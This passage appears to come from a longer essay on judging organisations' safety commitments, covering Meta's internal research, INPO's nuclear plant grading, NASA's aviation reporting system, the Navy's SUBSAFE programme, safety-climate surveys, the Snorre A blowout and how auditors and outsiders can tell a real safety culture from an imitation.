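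Companies have a legal incentive not to study the harm their products may cause. Internal research can turn ordinary carelessness into a knowing violation, which brings larger penalties, and it gives plaintiffs documents to show a jury. A company that has done no research can say it did not know of a danger. It can still be liable for negligence if a reasonable company would have discovered the danger, but that is harder to prove than knowledge recorded in the company's own documents.

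One of Meta's studies suggests that pressure to keep unfavorable research quiet existed before Frances Haugen's 2021 leak. In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran an experiment called Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to a legal brief made public in 2025. Meta ended the project, and staff wrote internally that media coverage of the company had influenced the results. One employee compared keeping quiet about the findings to the conduct of tobacco companies. In December 2020, Meta answered "No" when senators asked in writing whether it could determine if teenage girls' greater use of its platforms was correlated with signs of depression.

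Meta says it stopped the Mercury study because the method was flawed. People who give up Facebook know they have, and may report feeling better because they expect to. The study also did not focus on teenage girls, so it does not by itself show that Meta's answer to the senators was false. But Meta could have run a better study if it distrusted the result. In a larger experiment that independent economists published the same year, people who left Facebook for four weeks reported a small improvement in well-being.

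Researchers say that conditions worsened after the leak. In September 2025 Jason Sattizahn, who had studied virtual reality at Meta, told a Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had restricted and altered research on harm to children. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022. The number of approved studies does not show whether lawyers kept researchers from asking certain questions.

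Courts can reduce companies' incentive to hide unwelcome research by penalising them more heavily for false assurances than for the research that exposes them. New Mexico's law on deceptive statements comes close to this, since a company that publishes an unwelcome finding has not deceived anyone about it. But the finding could still count against the company in a negligence case, so publishing it does not remove the incentive.

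Regulators can also require companies to share information. European law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create and to give approved researchers access to data. The August settlement requires Meta to give its auditor data on how well several of the new protections work, including the pauses that interrupt long sessions, and the auditor must publish a summary of each report. Meta also announced that it would set up an independent foundation for research on social media and share the data of users who consented. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the agreement or the court's judgment, so the states cannot use either document to make Meta create it.

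## Where safety commitments did change practice

Some organisations in dangerous industries have promised to take safety more seriously and then worked differently for decades. American nuclear operators did so after Three Mile Island, the aviation industry after a crash in 1974, and the US Navy after it lost a submarine in 1963. Skeptics have to explain these cases, and anyone judging a newer promise needs to know why these organisations kept theirs.

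### How nuclear operators grade one another

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the industry to police its own standards of excellence as well as obey stricter federal rules. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the nonprofit Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees (1994) treated INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. By his account, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident, but afterwards they all knew that one badly run plant could ruin the rest.

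In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered whether oil companies should copy INPO, and described its inspections of nuclear plants. Each inspection took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant, and every site had one every two years. About a third of the 20 or so inspectors were permanent staff, another third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They watched crews handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, engineering and training. INPO deliberately avoided checklists, which encourage people to tick boxes.

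INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and showed them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO announced only the sites that got a 1.

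The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Utilities insure their plants against damage through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for sites with good grades. In 2010 the insurer could look at the grades in INPO's office but not take copies. By 2025 the utilities had instructed INPO to give the insurer the evaluation reports, according to INPO's part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight.

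The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) established its authority at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported widespread problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the owner's response did not satisfy it, and eventually the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's own last resort is to suspend a member, and it needed more than three years and the NRC's legal powers to bring about these changes.

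A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time, and from about 2008 they ran more than 90% of the time, according to Claims Journal (2010). INPO put the median above 93% at the end of 2024, on a slightly different measure. Automatic emergency shutdowns also became much rarer, though shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024.

Running time measures output more directly than safety, but a plant with unreliable equipment does badly on both. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Utilities therefore gained financially from much of what INPO asked of them, as chemical companies did from preventing accidents under Responsible Care.

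INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every utility belongs to it and the NRC tightened its own rules at the same time. Camacho cites a 1998 modelling study in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

INPO's board consists mainly of chief executives whose plants it grades, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether INPO can be impartial about the companies that fund it. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) describes how the industry resisted "intrusive" federal inspection of plant management after Three Mile Island, and how the NRC deferred to INPO in the mid-1980s. On this account, INPO partly replaced the public oversight it was meant to supplement.

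INPO also keeps its grades secret so that staff will speak frankly to inspectors. Outsiders have to rely on its general statements, which sometimes seem inconsistent. In January 2025 INPO wrote that its goal of halving "consequential events", which can precede more serious ones, was "proving to be challenging". A year later Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that the industry had beaten every annual target. Both statements may be true, but the public cannot check them.

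### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, designed to resist corrosion rather than pressure, was still holding back the water.

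The corrosion had gone on for years. Rust and boric acid kept clogging filters in the reactor building, and staff kept replacing them. Managers had repeatedly postponed a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. The NRC wanted plants of this type to check for cracked nozzles by the end of 2001, but the owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the company's costs had influenced that decision. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the NRC about its inspections.

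INPO had been inspecting American plants for about two decades by then. On its normal schedule, its inspectors would have visited Davis-Besse at least once while the acid was corroding the lid. Neither they nor the NRC, which considered the plant a good performer, recognised the danger in time. In 2003 INPO began sending specialist teams to plants to look for leaks and corrosion of this kind.

The near-disaster at Davis-Besse does not cancel the improvement across about a hundred reactors, but it does make high running time weaker evidence of safety, since a plant that postpones an inspection also runs for longer. Official ratings call for the same caution. In its 2026 annual assessment, the NRC put no reactor in the worst three of its five performance categories, but it had also thought well of Davis-Besse in 2001 and was wrong.

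### Why pilots report to NASA instead of their regulator

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low the controller's clearance allowed them to go. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

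The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a programme in 1975 to collect reports of safety incidents. Pilots and controllers were reluctant to confess to an agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA paid NASA, which had no such power, to run the programme. It opened in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System and later became a model for hospitals. NASA's analysts call the sender if they need more information, then make the report anonymous.

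Two protections encourage people to report. A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use a report against the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension on these conditions:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
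- The person sent the report within ten days.

These conditions turn the central distinction of a just culture into rules that a pilot can read beforehand. RaDonda Vaught had no such protection when she reported her error at Vanderbilt.

Aviation became far safer. According to the oil spill commission, major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. That means the risk per flight fell by about 97% or more. But over half of that period came before NASA's reporting system opened, and better aircraft and air traffic control contributed too. The reports can't be used to measure a trend in safety, because reporting is voluntary.

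NASA has received more than two million reports, which suggests that the FAA kept its promise not to use them to punish the senders. If the FAA had broken that promise, people would probably have stopped sending reports. The arrangement held because the FAA gave up control of information it might later have been tempted to use.

### What the Navy requires before a submarine dives

USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the exact cause was unknown but that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the condition that testing did not delay the vessel. Of those tested, 14% were substandard, which implies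 more than 400 among the 3,000.

Within two months the Navy had set up SUBSAFE. Its narrow purpose is to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. The Navy certifies the design, materials, fabrication and testing of every part this depends on. Workers sign a record of each job, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. If a record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

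Auditors check the records and a sample of the equipment before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea. They also audit shipyards, contractors and Navy headquarters. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved, and a separate safety office runs the audits. Many designers and senior managers also go to sea on the first trials, so they share the risk with the crew.

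Even so, standards slipped. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that people had become complacent because of past success and had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy had made the safety office independent in 1985, partly to stop this. In annual training, staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. Many of those were early, primitive boats, so the 18 years after the Second World War, when it lost three, make a fairer comparison. At that rate it would have lost about eight more in the next 50 years. Instead it lost one at sea, the *Scorpion*, in May 1968, with 99 men on board.

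Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, and Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee, has said the same of its first 50 years. The claim is correct because the *Scorpion* was not certified when it was lost. Excluding it makes sense in judging whether certification works, but it should count in judging whether the Navy kept its commitment, because five years after *Thresher* the Navy sent the submarine to sea uncertified after cutting safety work from its overhaul. Sullivan said the evidence indicated that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss, but investigators never established the cause with certainty.

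The record also omits the USS *Miami*, which the Navy scrapped after a shipyard worker set fire to it in 2012. That omission is reasonable because SUBSAFE does not cover fire. Even with the *Scorpion* included, losses fell substantially, though better designs and training must account for some of the decline.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Reactors and submarines are unusually dangerous and closely watched. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied more ordinary American industrial plants, all subject to the Clean Air Act, from 1993 to 2003. They asked when plants that had promised to regulate themselves kept that promise. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with a history of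 breaking the rules were significantly less likely to follow through.

The findings on surveillance and threats can both be true. Close inspection is likely to expose neglect, while a company that makes a promise under threat may only want the threat to go away.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that plants which promised to police themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also scrutinised these plants less. The study found strong evidence of both effects among plants with clean records but none among plants with worse ones, so regulators can learn most from a promise of self-policing when the plant already has a clean record.

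If surveillance helps companies keep their promises, a regulator that monitors a company less because it has made a promise may undo the benefit. The oil spill commission gave an extreme example from finance. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later the agency's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

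The NRC faces a milder version of this choice. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's assessments were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has defended a plan for fewer NRC inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But Peach Bottom closed because the NRC ordered it to, and some companies now designing reactors have not joined INPO. Of nine companies in a federal programme to test new reactors, only one belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers in April 2026. Several others said they might join, though one of them thought it was too early to commit. Most companies hoping to build reactors have never built one, so they have not seen INPO save money.

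### Statements that run ahead of practice

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that a gap between an organisation's words and its conduct can be useful, though skeptics usually count it against the organisation. They were writing about corporate social responsibility (CSR), the voluntary social and environmental commitments that companies make. They thought that announcing an ideal could stimulate improvement even if the company never fully lived up to it.

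A safety commitment could change practice if employees and outsiders quote it back to the managers who made it. Lisa Koep interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one executive told her that public statements act as a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing. INPO's early history fits this explanation. The utilities committed themselves to excellence in 1979, when they had no shared system for inspecting plants, and INPO built one over the next few years.

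But a statement can also replace the action it promises. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2019), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, acknowledged that treating talk as a kind of action might give the impression that talk is enough. They argued that it is uncertain whether talk will lead to further action, because that depends on how other people respond. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) describes how staff can scrutinize their managers' stated aspirations and disengage if the managers keep repeating them while practice stays the same.

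None of this research shows how often statements improve practice and how often they replace it. The arguments are largely theoretical, and the people Koep interviewed were describing the value of their own field. In the cases above, someone else could enforce or check the promise. Nuclear executives let their competitors grade them, and the FAA wrote its promise to pilots into a regulation. Without such an arrangement, an employee who quotes the promise to a manager has to rely on the manager's goodwill.

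### The cases that nobody investigates

The skeptics' best-known examples come from organisations that had disasters. Kroll and colleagues, for instance, drew their lessons for AI from catastrophes such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Commissions rarely investigate organisations that have not had a disaster, so these examples cannot show what share of safety statements are empty.

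Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies publish the same safety statement, and that 800 act on it and 200 do not. Over 20 years, one of the 800 has a disaster, and so do 20 of the 200. A skeptic who studies those 21 companies will find that 20 of them, or about 95%, had not acted on their statements, although this was true of only 20% of all the companies.

Studying only disasters can also make ordinary faults look like causes. Investigators at Texas City found postponed repairs and ignored warnings, but many plants that never explode probably have some of both. To learn how much these faults add to the danger, researchers need to compare plants that had accidents with plants that did not. Near-accidents such as Davis-Besse help too. Edward Blandford and Michael May, in a paper for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, drew lessons from small nuclear incidents as well as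 large accidents and stressed that an incident of any size is a reason to pursue high standards.

This selection problem seriously undermines the claim that most safety statements are empty or insincere. It matters much less for the weaker claim that a statement deserves little weight on its own, which requires only that careless organisations make the same statements as careful ones. Researchers have also found empty commitments without starting from a disaster, including King and Lenox in the chemical industry and Dixon-Woods and colleagues in English intensive care.

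Success stories also have a selection problem, because people admire INPO and SUBSAFE partly for the absence of later disasters. About 100 American reactors have run for 45 years since Three Mile Island, or roughly 4,500 reactor-years, without another meltdown. If the true risk were one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of this record would be about 64%. If the risk were five times higher, the chance would still be about 11%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by about six to one, which leaves some room for luck. Submarine losses were common enough before 1963 that luck is a much less likely explanation for their near disappearance.

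## What evidence tells a real safety culture from an imitation

Outsiders judging an organisation's safety culture are choosing between two explanations of what they see. Either the organisation gives safety real weight when it conflicts with other aims, or it has the policies and job titles of a safety culture but gives way when a conflict comes. An observation helps to tell these apart only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. In the same way, a long record without meltdowns is evidence of low risk because such a record is more likely when the risk is low.

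Most organisations fall somewhere between a real safety culture and an imitation, and departments within the same organisation may differ. But treating these as the only two possibilities makes it easier to judge how strong a piece of evidence is.

### How far evidence should change an outsider's mind

The calculation uses odds, which compare the probability that the culture is real with the probability that it is an imitation:

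posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds are the outsider's odds that the culture is real before and after seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the culture is real divided by its probability if the culture is an imitation.

Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a company's safety culture is real. The figures in the table are illustrative.

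| What the company does | Probability if real | Probability if imitation | Likelihood ratio | New probability that the culture is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety statement | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| Delays a profitable product because of a safety concern | 40% | 10% | 4 | 50% |
| Has the same concern and launches on time | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 14% |

The statement again changes the estimate very little. The delay multiplies the odds of a real culture by 4, from 1/4 to even. Most companies with a real culture in this example would not have delayed, but the delay is still strong evidence because companies with an imitation culture would delay much less often.

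Likelihood ratios multiply only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Five independent signs with a ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of 32, enough to raise the probability that a safety culture is real from 20% to 89%. But if one consultant supplied the safety policy, the training course, the staff survey, the award scheme and the annual report, the five together may be little stronger evidence than one of them, which would raise the probability only to 33%.

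Nobody has measured these probabilities for real companies, so outsiders have to estimate them. Reasonable people can interpret the evidence the same way and still reach different conclusions. A skeptic who starts at 5% because of the record of earlier industries should move only to about 17% after the delay. The rule is still useful because anyone who applies it has to ask what a company with an imitation culture would have done in the same position.

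### When a cost is convincing

A company that delays a product loses money, but the loss alone does not make the delay good evidence. An act works as a costly signal if its price lies between two benefits:

benefit to a pretender < price < benefit to a sincere company

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay costs a company $50 million and earns it $30 million in goodwill from customers, staff and regulators. A company that cares only about the goodwill would lose $20 million by delaying. A company that also values preventing the harm, at $40 million, would delay, because the total benefit of $70 million exceeds the cost.

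If more press attention raises the goodwill to $60 million, the pretender will delay too, and outsiders can no longer tell the companies apart. Praise for costly acts can therefore make those acts weaker evidence of commitment. A delay is also poor evidence if the company had no choice, because the product was not ready or a regulator would have blocked it.

Sometimes the cost of a safety practice varies between companies more than its benefit does. For example, letting any worker stop production costs little at a plant in good repair, where workers seldom have a reason to do it, but a lot at a plant that has been postponing repairs.

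A costly signal shows that managers will pay for safety, but they may not know what to spend the money on. Much of BP's extra maintenance spending at Texas City, for example, went on repairing breakdowns. Outsiders therefore also need evidence about the work itself, which organisations usually offer as surveys, incident reports and audits.

### What culture surveys predict

Safety questionnaires measure what researchers usually call "safety climate", meaning employees' perceptions of their workplace's safety policies, procedures and practices. For example, employees might rate how much they agree that "Safety is given a high priority by management".

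A large body of research supports these surveys. Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst wrote in *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (2018) that five earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, left little doubt that safety climate predicts safety behaviour and accidents. In their own analysis of 120 samples and 81,213 people, questionnaires written for one industry were better than general ones at predicting how safely people behaved.

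The strength of the relationship depends on what researchers compare with the survey. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) reviews meta-analyses in which a better safety climate had correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 with accidents and injuries, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlations with safe behaviour were stronger, at 0.43 to 0.61, but employees reported that behaviour themselves, and people who rate their company too favourably may do the same for their own conduct.

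It is also unclear whether a poor safety climate leads to injuries or results from them. Many researchers surveyed employees after the injuries they were trying to explain, so the injuries could have caused the poor scores. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) separated these studies from those that measured climate first, and found that injuries predicted a workplace's later climate better than climate predicted later injuries. An earlier meta-analysis by the psychologist Sharon Clarke had suggested the opposite, but it mixed individuals' perceptions with those of whole groups. Beus and colleagues also found that employees' perception of managers' commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries among the topics such surveys cover.

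Unreported injuries may make safety-climate surveys look less accurate than they are. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees do not report up to two thirds of workplace injuries, partly because they fear discipline or losing bonuses. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* cites research that found more under-reporting in organisations with a poorer safety climate. If so, injury records make workplaces with a poor climate look safer than they are, which weakens the measured link between climate and injuries.

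### The survey of American nuclear plants

Injuries are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster, as BP's refineries showed, so the study by Morrow and colleagues is especially valuable. In the summer of 2010 they surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of those operating, and got 2,876 usable responses. They compared each site's average survey score with 11 measures of its performance that year and the next. A negative number in the table means that sites with better scores had fewer problems.

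| Measure of performance | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Inspection findings that pointed to wider weaknesses | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Safety complaints from staff to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Rate of industrial accidents | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

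Of the 22 correlations between the overall score and performance, 13 were statistically significant. We would expect about one by chance, so the survey was measuring something real. The accident rate, the measure closest to BP's injury rate, was the only one of the 11 performance measures that did not correlate significantly with the score in either year.

Converting these modest correlations into likelihood ratios lets us compare them with other evidence. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 in size means that about 60% of the better-performing half of sites will score in the top half of the survey, as will about 40% of the worse-performing half. A score in the top half therefore has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. That is much stronger evidence than a safety statement, but much weaker than the costly delay in the earlier example.

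Nearly everyone agreed with statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", which averaged 6.54 out of 7, and the answers had little connection with most measures of performance. Statements about whether staff in general questioned things and reported problems promptly were more useful, perhaps because people are more candid about their workplace than about themselves. Sites that scored poorly on these statements had more complaints to the NRC in the same year and the next.

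Morrow and colleagues warned that a single survey cannot establish cause, and that no score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. They worked for the NRC and INPO, which both have an interest in measuring culture, but much of the performance data came from records made for other purposes.

People may also answer a survey differently when something depends on the result. In 2009 Norway's rail safety regulator authorised the national rail administration to operate for three years on condition that it improve its safety management, including its safety culture. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) reports that the consulting firm DNV was to assess the culture, monitor the improvement and then assess it again. An organisation in that position has a strong reason to want a better second result.

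### The good survey before the Snorre A blowout

A survey that works moderately well across 63 sites can still give a badly wrong result for a single site. The best-known example is Snorre A, a floating oil platform in the Norwegian North Sea. The oil company Statoil, now Equinor, took over the platform in January 2003, and researchers surveyed the platform's safety culture that year.

On 28 November 2004, workers on the Snorre A platform were pulling pipe out of a damaged well so that the company could reuse part of the well. The movement sucked gas up from the reservoir. The gas escaped through worn casing and came up through the seabed beneath the platform, which had 216 people on board. In *Blowout on Snorre A*, a history for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, Lindberg describes the crew looking down at a sea "boiling" with gas. Most of them left by helicopter. The last 35 restarted the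 generators, at the risk of igniting the gas, and pumped in heavy mud, which stopped the flow the next morning. Norway's petroleum safety regulator concluded that "only chance and favourable circumstances" had prevented a major accident.

In *Assessing Safety Culture*, Antonsen (2009) compared the 2003 survey with two investigations of the blowout. The survey had found a good safety culture, but the investigators described nearly the opposite.

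One reason may be that the survey covered the platform, while much of the trouble was on land. Of the 28 breaches the regulator listed, 21 occurred there while Statoil was planning the work. The regulator praised the commitment of the people who stayed on board. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, likewise credited the crew's imagination with saving the platform and blamed a culture of optimising business performance for the danger. A survey could have been right about the crew and still missed the risk they faced. The survey had also been taken more than a year earlier, and Statoil had reorganised since.

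A Dutch case avoids the time-gap problem. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) reports a September 2013 survey of an air force helicopter squadron, answered by 31 of its 76 members. For each of 28 topics, respondents saw five descriptions in random order, ranging from an immature culture to a mature one, and chose the one that best matched their workplace. On one topic, 87% chose the most mature description, that everyone could judge safety for themselves and act on it. On another, 63% said that crews could be trusted to recognise when to set a rule aside.

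The next month, one of the squadron's crews refused a parking spot because it looked too tight. As they turned to park elsewhere, the rotor blades hit a light post. The co-pilot had seen the post but thought it was far enough away and did not mention it. Investigators blamed the crew's departures from the rules, though the survey had scored the freedom to depart from them as a sign of maturity. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues concluded that the survey had predicted the opposite of what happened.

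One accident is too little evidence for that conclusion. A squadron with a good culture can still hit a light post, and the investigators knew the outcome when they judged the crew's decisions. If the blades had missed the post, refusing a tight parking spot would probably have looked like good judgement. There is stronger evidence that the survey gave no warning than that its results pointed in the wrong direction.

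In *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016) looked for warnings in safety climate scores before three major close calls on Norwegian offshore installations. Only one installation had scored below the industry average a year earlier. Changes in the scores over time were so small that the researchers doubted managers would have acted on them.

These cases and the nuclear survey are compatible. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 helps a regulator decide which of 63 sites to visit first, but it gives the manager of one platform little reason to feel safe. Something also went wrong in each of these cases, so they cannot show how often a good score is deserved.

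### Why more error reports can be a good sign

Outsiders often take a rising number of reported errors as bad news. But the number depends both on how many errors people make and on how many they report:

reported errors = errors made × share reported

Suppose one hospital ward makes 100 errors in a year and reports 10% of them, while another makes 50 and reports 60%. The safer ward will report 30 errors, and the more dangerous one will report 10.

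In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, an organisational researcher at Harvard, studied medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors, but they had more detected errors, and the rate varied about tenfold between units. She suspected that staff in the better units were more willing to talk about mistakes, so she had a research assistant observe the units without knowing their error rates or survey results. The units he judged more open were largely those with more detected errors.

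Edmondson studied only eight units and could not observe the true number of errors. The better units might have made as many mistakes as the others, or more. But her explanation fits what pilots did when NASA offered them protection, and it suggests that a manager who rewards a low number of reports may discourage staff from reporting errors.

Who receives the reports also matters. In the nuclear survey, complaints to the NRC were more common at sites where staff saw less questioning of how things were done. Morrow and colleagues suggested that people go to the regulator when they have lost confidence in their own company's process. A large number of reports can therefore be a good sign if people make them internally, but a bad one if they go to outsiders. An organisation can also suppress the number of outside reports by threatening people who talk to outsiders.

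A company can inflate its count of internal safety reports by giving each employee a quota, which produces trivial reports about things like loose carpets. Outsiders learn more from whether managers act on serious reports, which managers at Stafford Hospital failed to do. Outsiders can also compare the reports with records that don't depend on anyone's willingness to speak up, such as deaths or equipment readings.

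### How deep an incident report goes

Organisations reveal something about themselves in deciding where to stop looking for causes. Statoil investigated the Snorre A blowout twice, with different results.

In January 2005 Equinor (2005) described the suction effect and the worn casing as the direct cause of the Snorre A gas leak. Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak* reported that the underlying causes were inadequate planning, poor appreciation of the risk and failure to follow the company's own documents. An executive said the task now was to make sure that people on Snorre followed the company's processes.

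The second analysis, which the company prepared with university researchers, asked why people had planned badly and ignored the documents. Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) lists its main conclusions:

- Statoil had integrated the Snorre organisation too slowly and weakly after taking over the field.
- Reorganisation had left responsibilities unclear while the platform was very busy.
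- The Snorre organisation did not understand risky operations well enough.
- The organisation had not sufficiently welcomed professional objections and critical questions.

A company that only wanted to close the matter would be unlikely to volunteer the last of these. But Statoil's disclosure was not entirely voluntary. The regulator had already published a severe report, and Statoil submitted its analysis to that regulator, so it had less to lose by being candid than it would have had before the inquiry. A report is better evidence of a real safety culture when the company admits something that outsiders could not easily have discovered.

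*Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian petroleum regulation, warned that investigators who explain a decision by a "poor HSE culture" (health, safety and environment) may stop looking for its causes too soon. It suggested that such explanations may have encouraged companies to focus on making workers follow the rules. A more thorough investigation report identifies the decisions that made breaking a rule seem normal, and who could have changed those decisions.

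### What auditors can and cannot see

Auditors can read records, inspect equipment, watch people work and interview them. The value of a clean audit as evidence depends partly on who chooses what the auditors see.

Suppose 5% of the maintenance records at a plant are false. An auditor who checks 20 at random has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finding nothing wrong. At a plant with honest records the chance is 100%, so a clean result is about 2.8 times as likely there. If the auditor checks 60 records, it is about 22 times as likely. But if managers pick the records, they can supply clean ones at either plant, so a clean result is about equally likely at both, however many records the auditor checks.

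Auditors have more difficulty with what nobody wrote down and with people who behave differently when watched. They can also accept the wrong kind of evidence. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 airliner was already proven on a military tanker. The system had worked on the tanker, but the airliner's version had important differences that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed.

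*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers, based on how much the auditors have to take on trust. It describes the first level as the peak of current practice in AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At the second level, they see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. They can rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. By this account, a clean audit of an AI company today cannot rule out that managers are deliberately faking a safety culture.

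The proposal recommends periodic, in-depth assessments of safety culture, with access to governance records and staff, because culture changes slowly. It also calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties and for rules that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Several people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain business from it. Their point about trust still holds, because depending on a company for both information and income gives an auditor two reasons to miss problems.

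### Six tests and how to fake them

An outsider learns most by asking about particular occasions. Almost any company can produce a policy that lets workers stop a dangerous job, so the outsider should ask who last used it, what the stop cost and what happened to that worker afterwards. If nobody has ever used it, either nothing has gone wrong or workers are afraid to use it, and the outsider needs to talk to them to find out which.

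How a company treats people who bring bad news is also evidence of its safety culture. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations accept and reward "curmudgeons", meaning relentlessly critical thinkers. A company can praise critics in general and still pass over for promotion the one who delayed a launch. Former employees can be good witnesses because they have less to lose by speaking, though some have grievances and others have signed agreements not to talk.

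Companies can fake the results of any of these tests to some extent, especially once they know which ones outsiders use. Faking several at once is harder when the evidence comes from different people, such as workers, former employees, regulators and auditors who chose their own samples.

| Test | In a real safety culture | In an imitation | How a company can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop work | Junior staff have stopped expensive work, and managers backed them even when it was a false alarm | A policy allows it, but nobody can name an occasion when someone used it | Publicise a cheap stop, or count planned pauses |
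| Treatment of people who bring bad news | They keep their prospects, and someone with authority acts on the warning | They lose influence or leave, and the problem remains | Give awards for minor reports while pushing out people who raise expensive problems |
| Money and staff | Safety staff can overrule a schedule, and their budget survives a bad year | Safety staff have senior titles but no veto, and managers cut their budget first | Relabel ordinary engineering as safety work |
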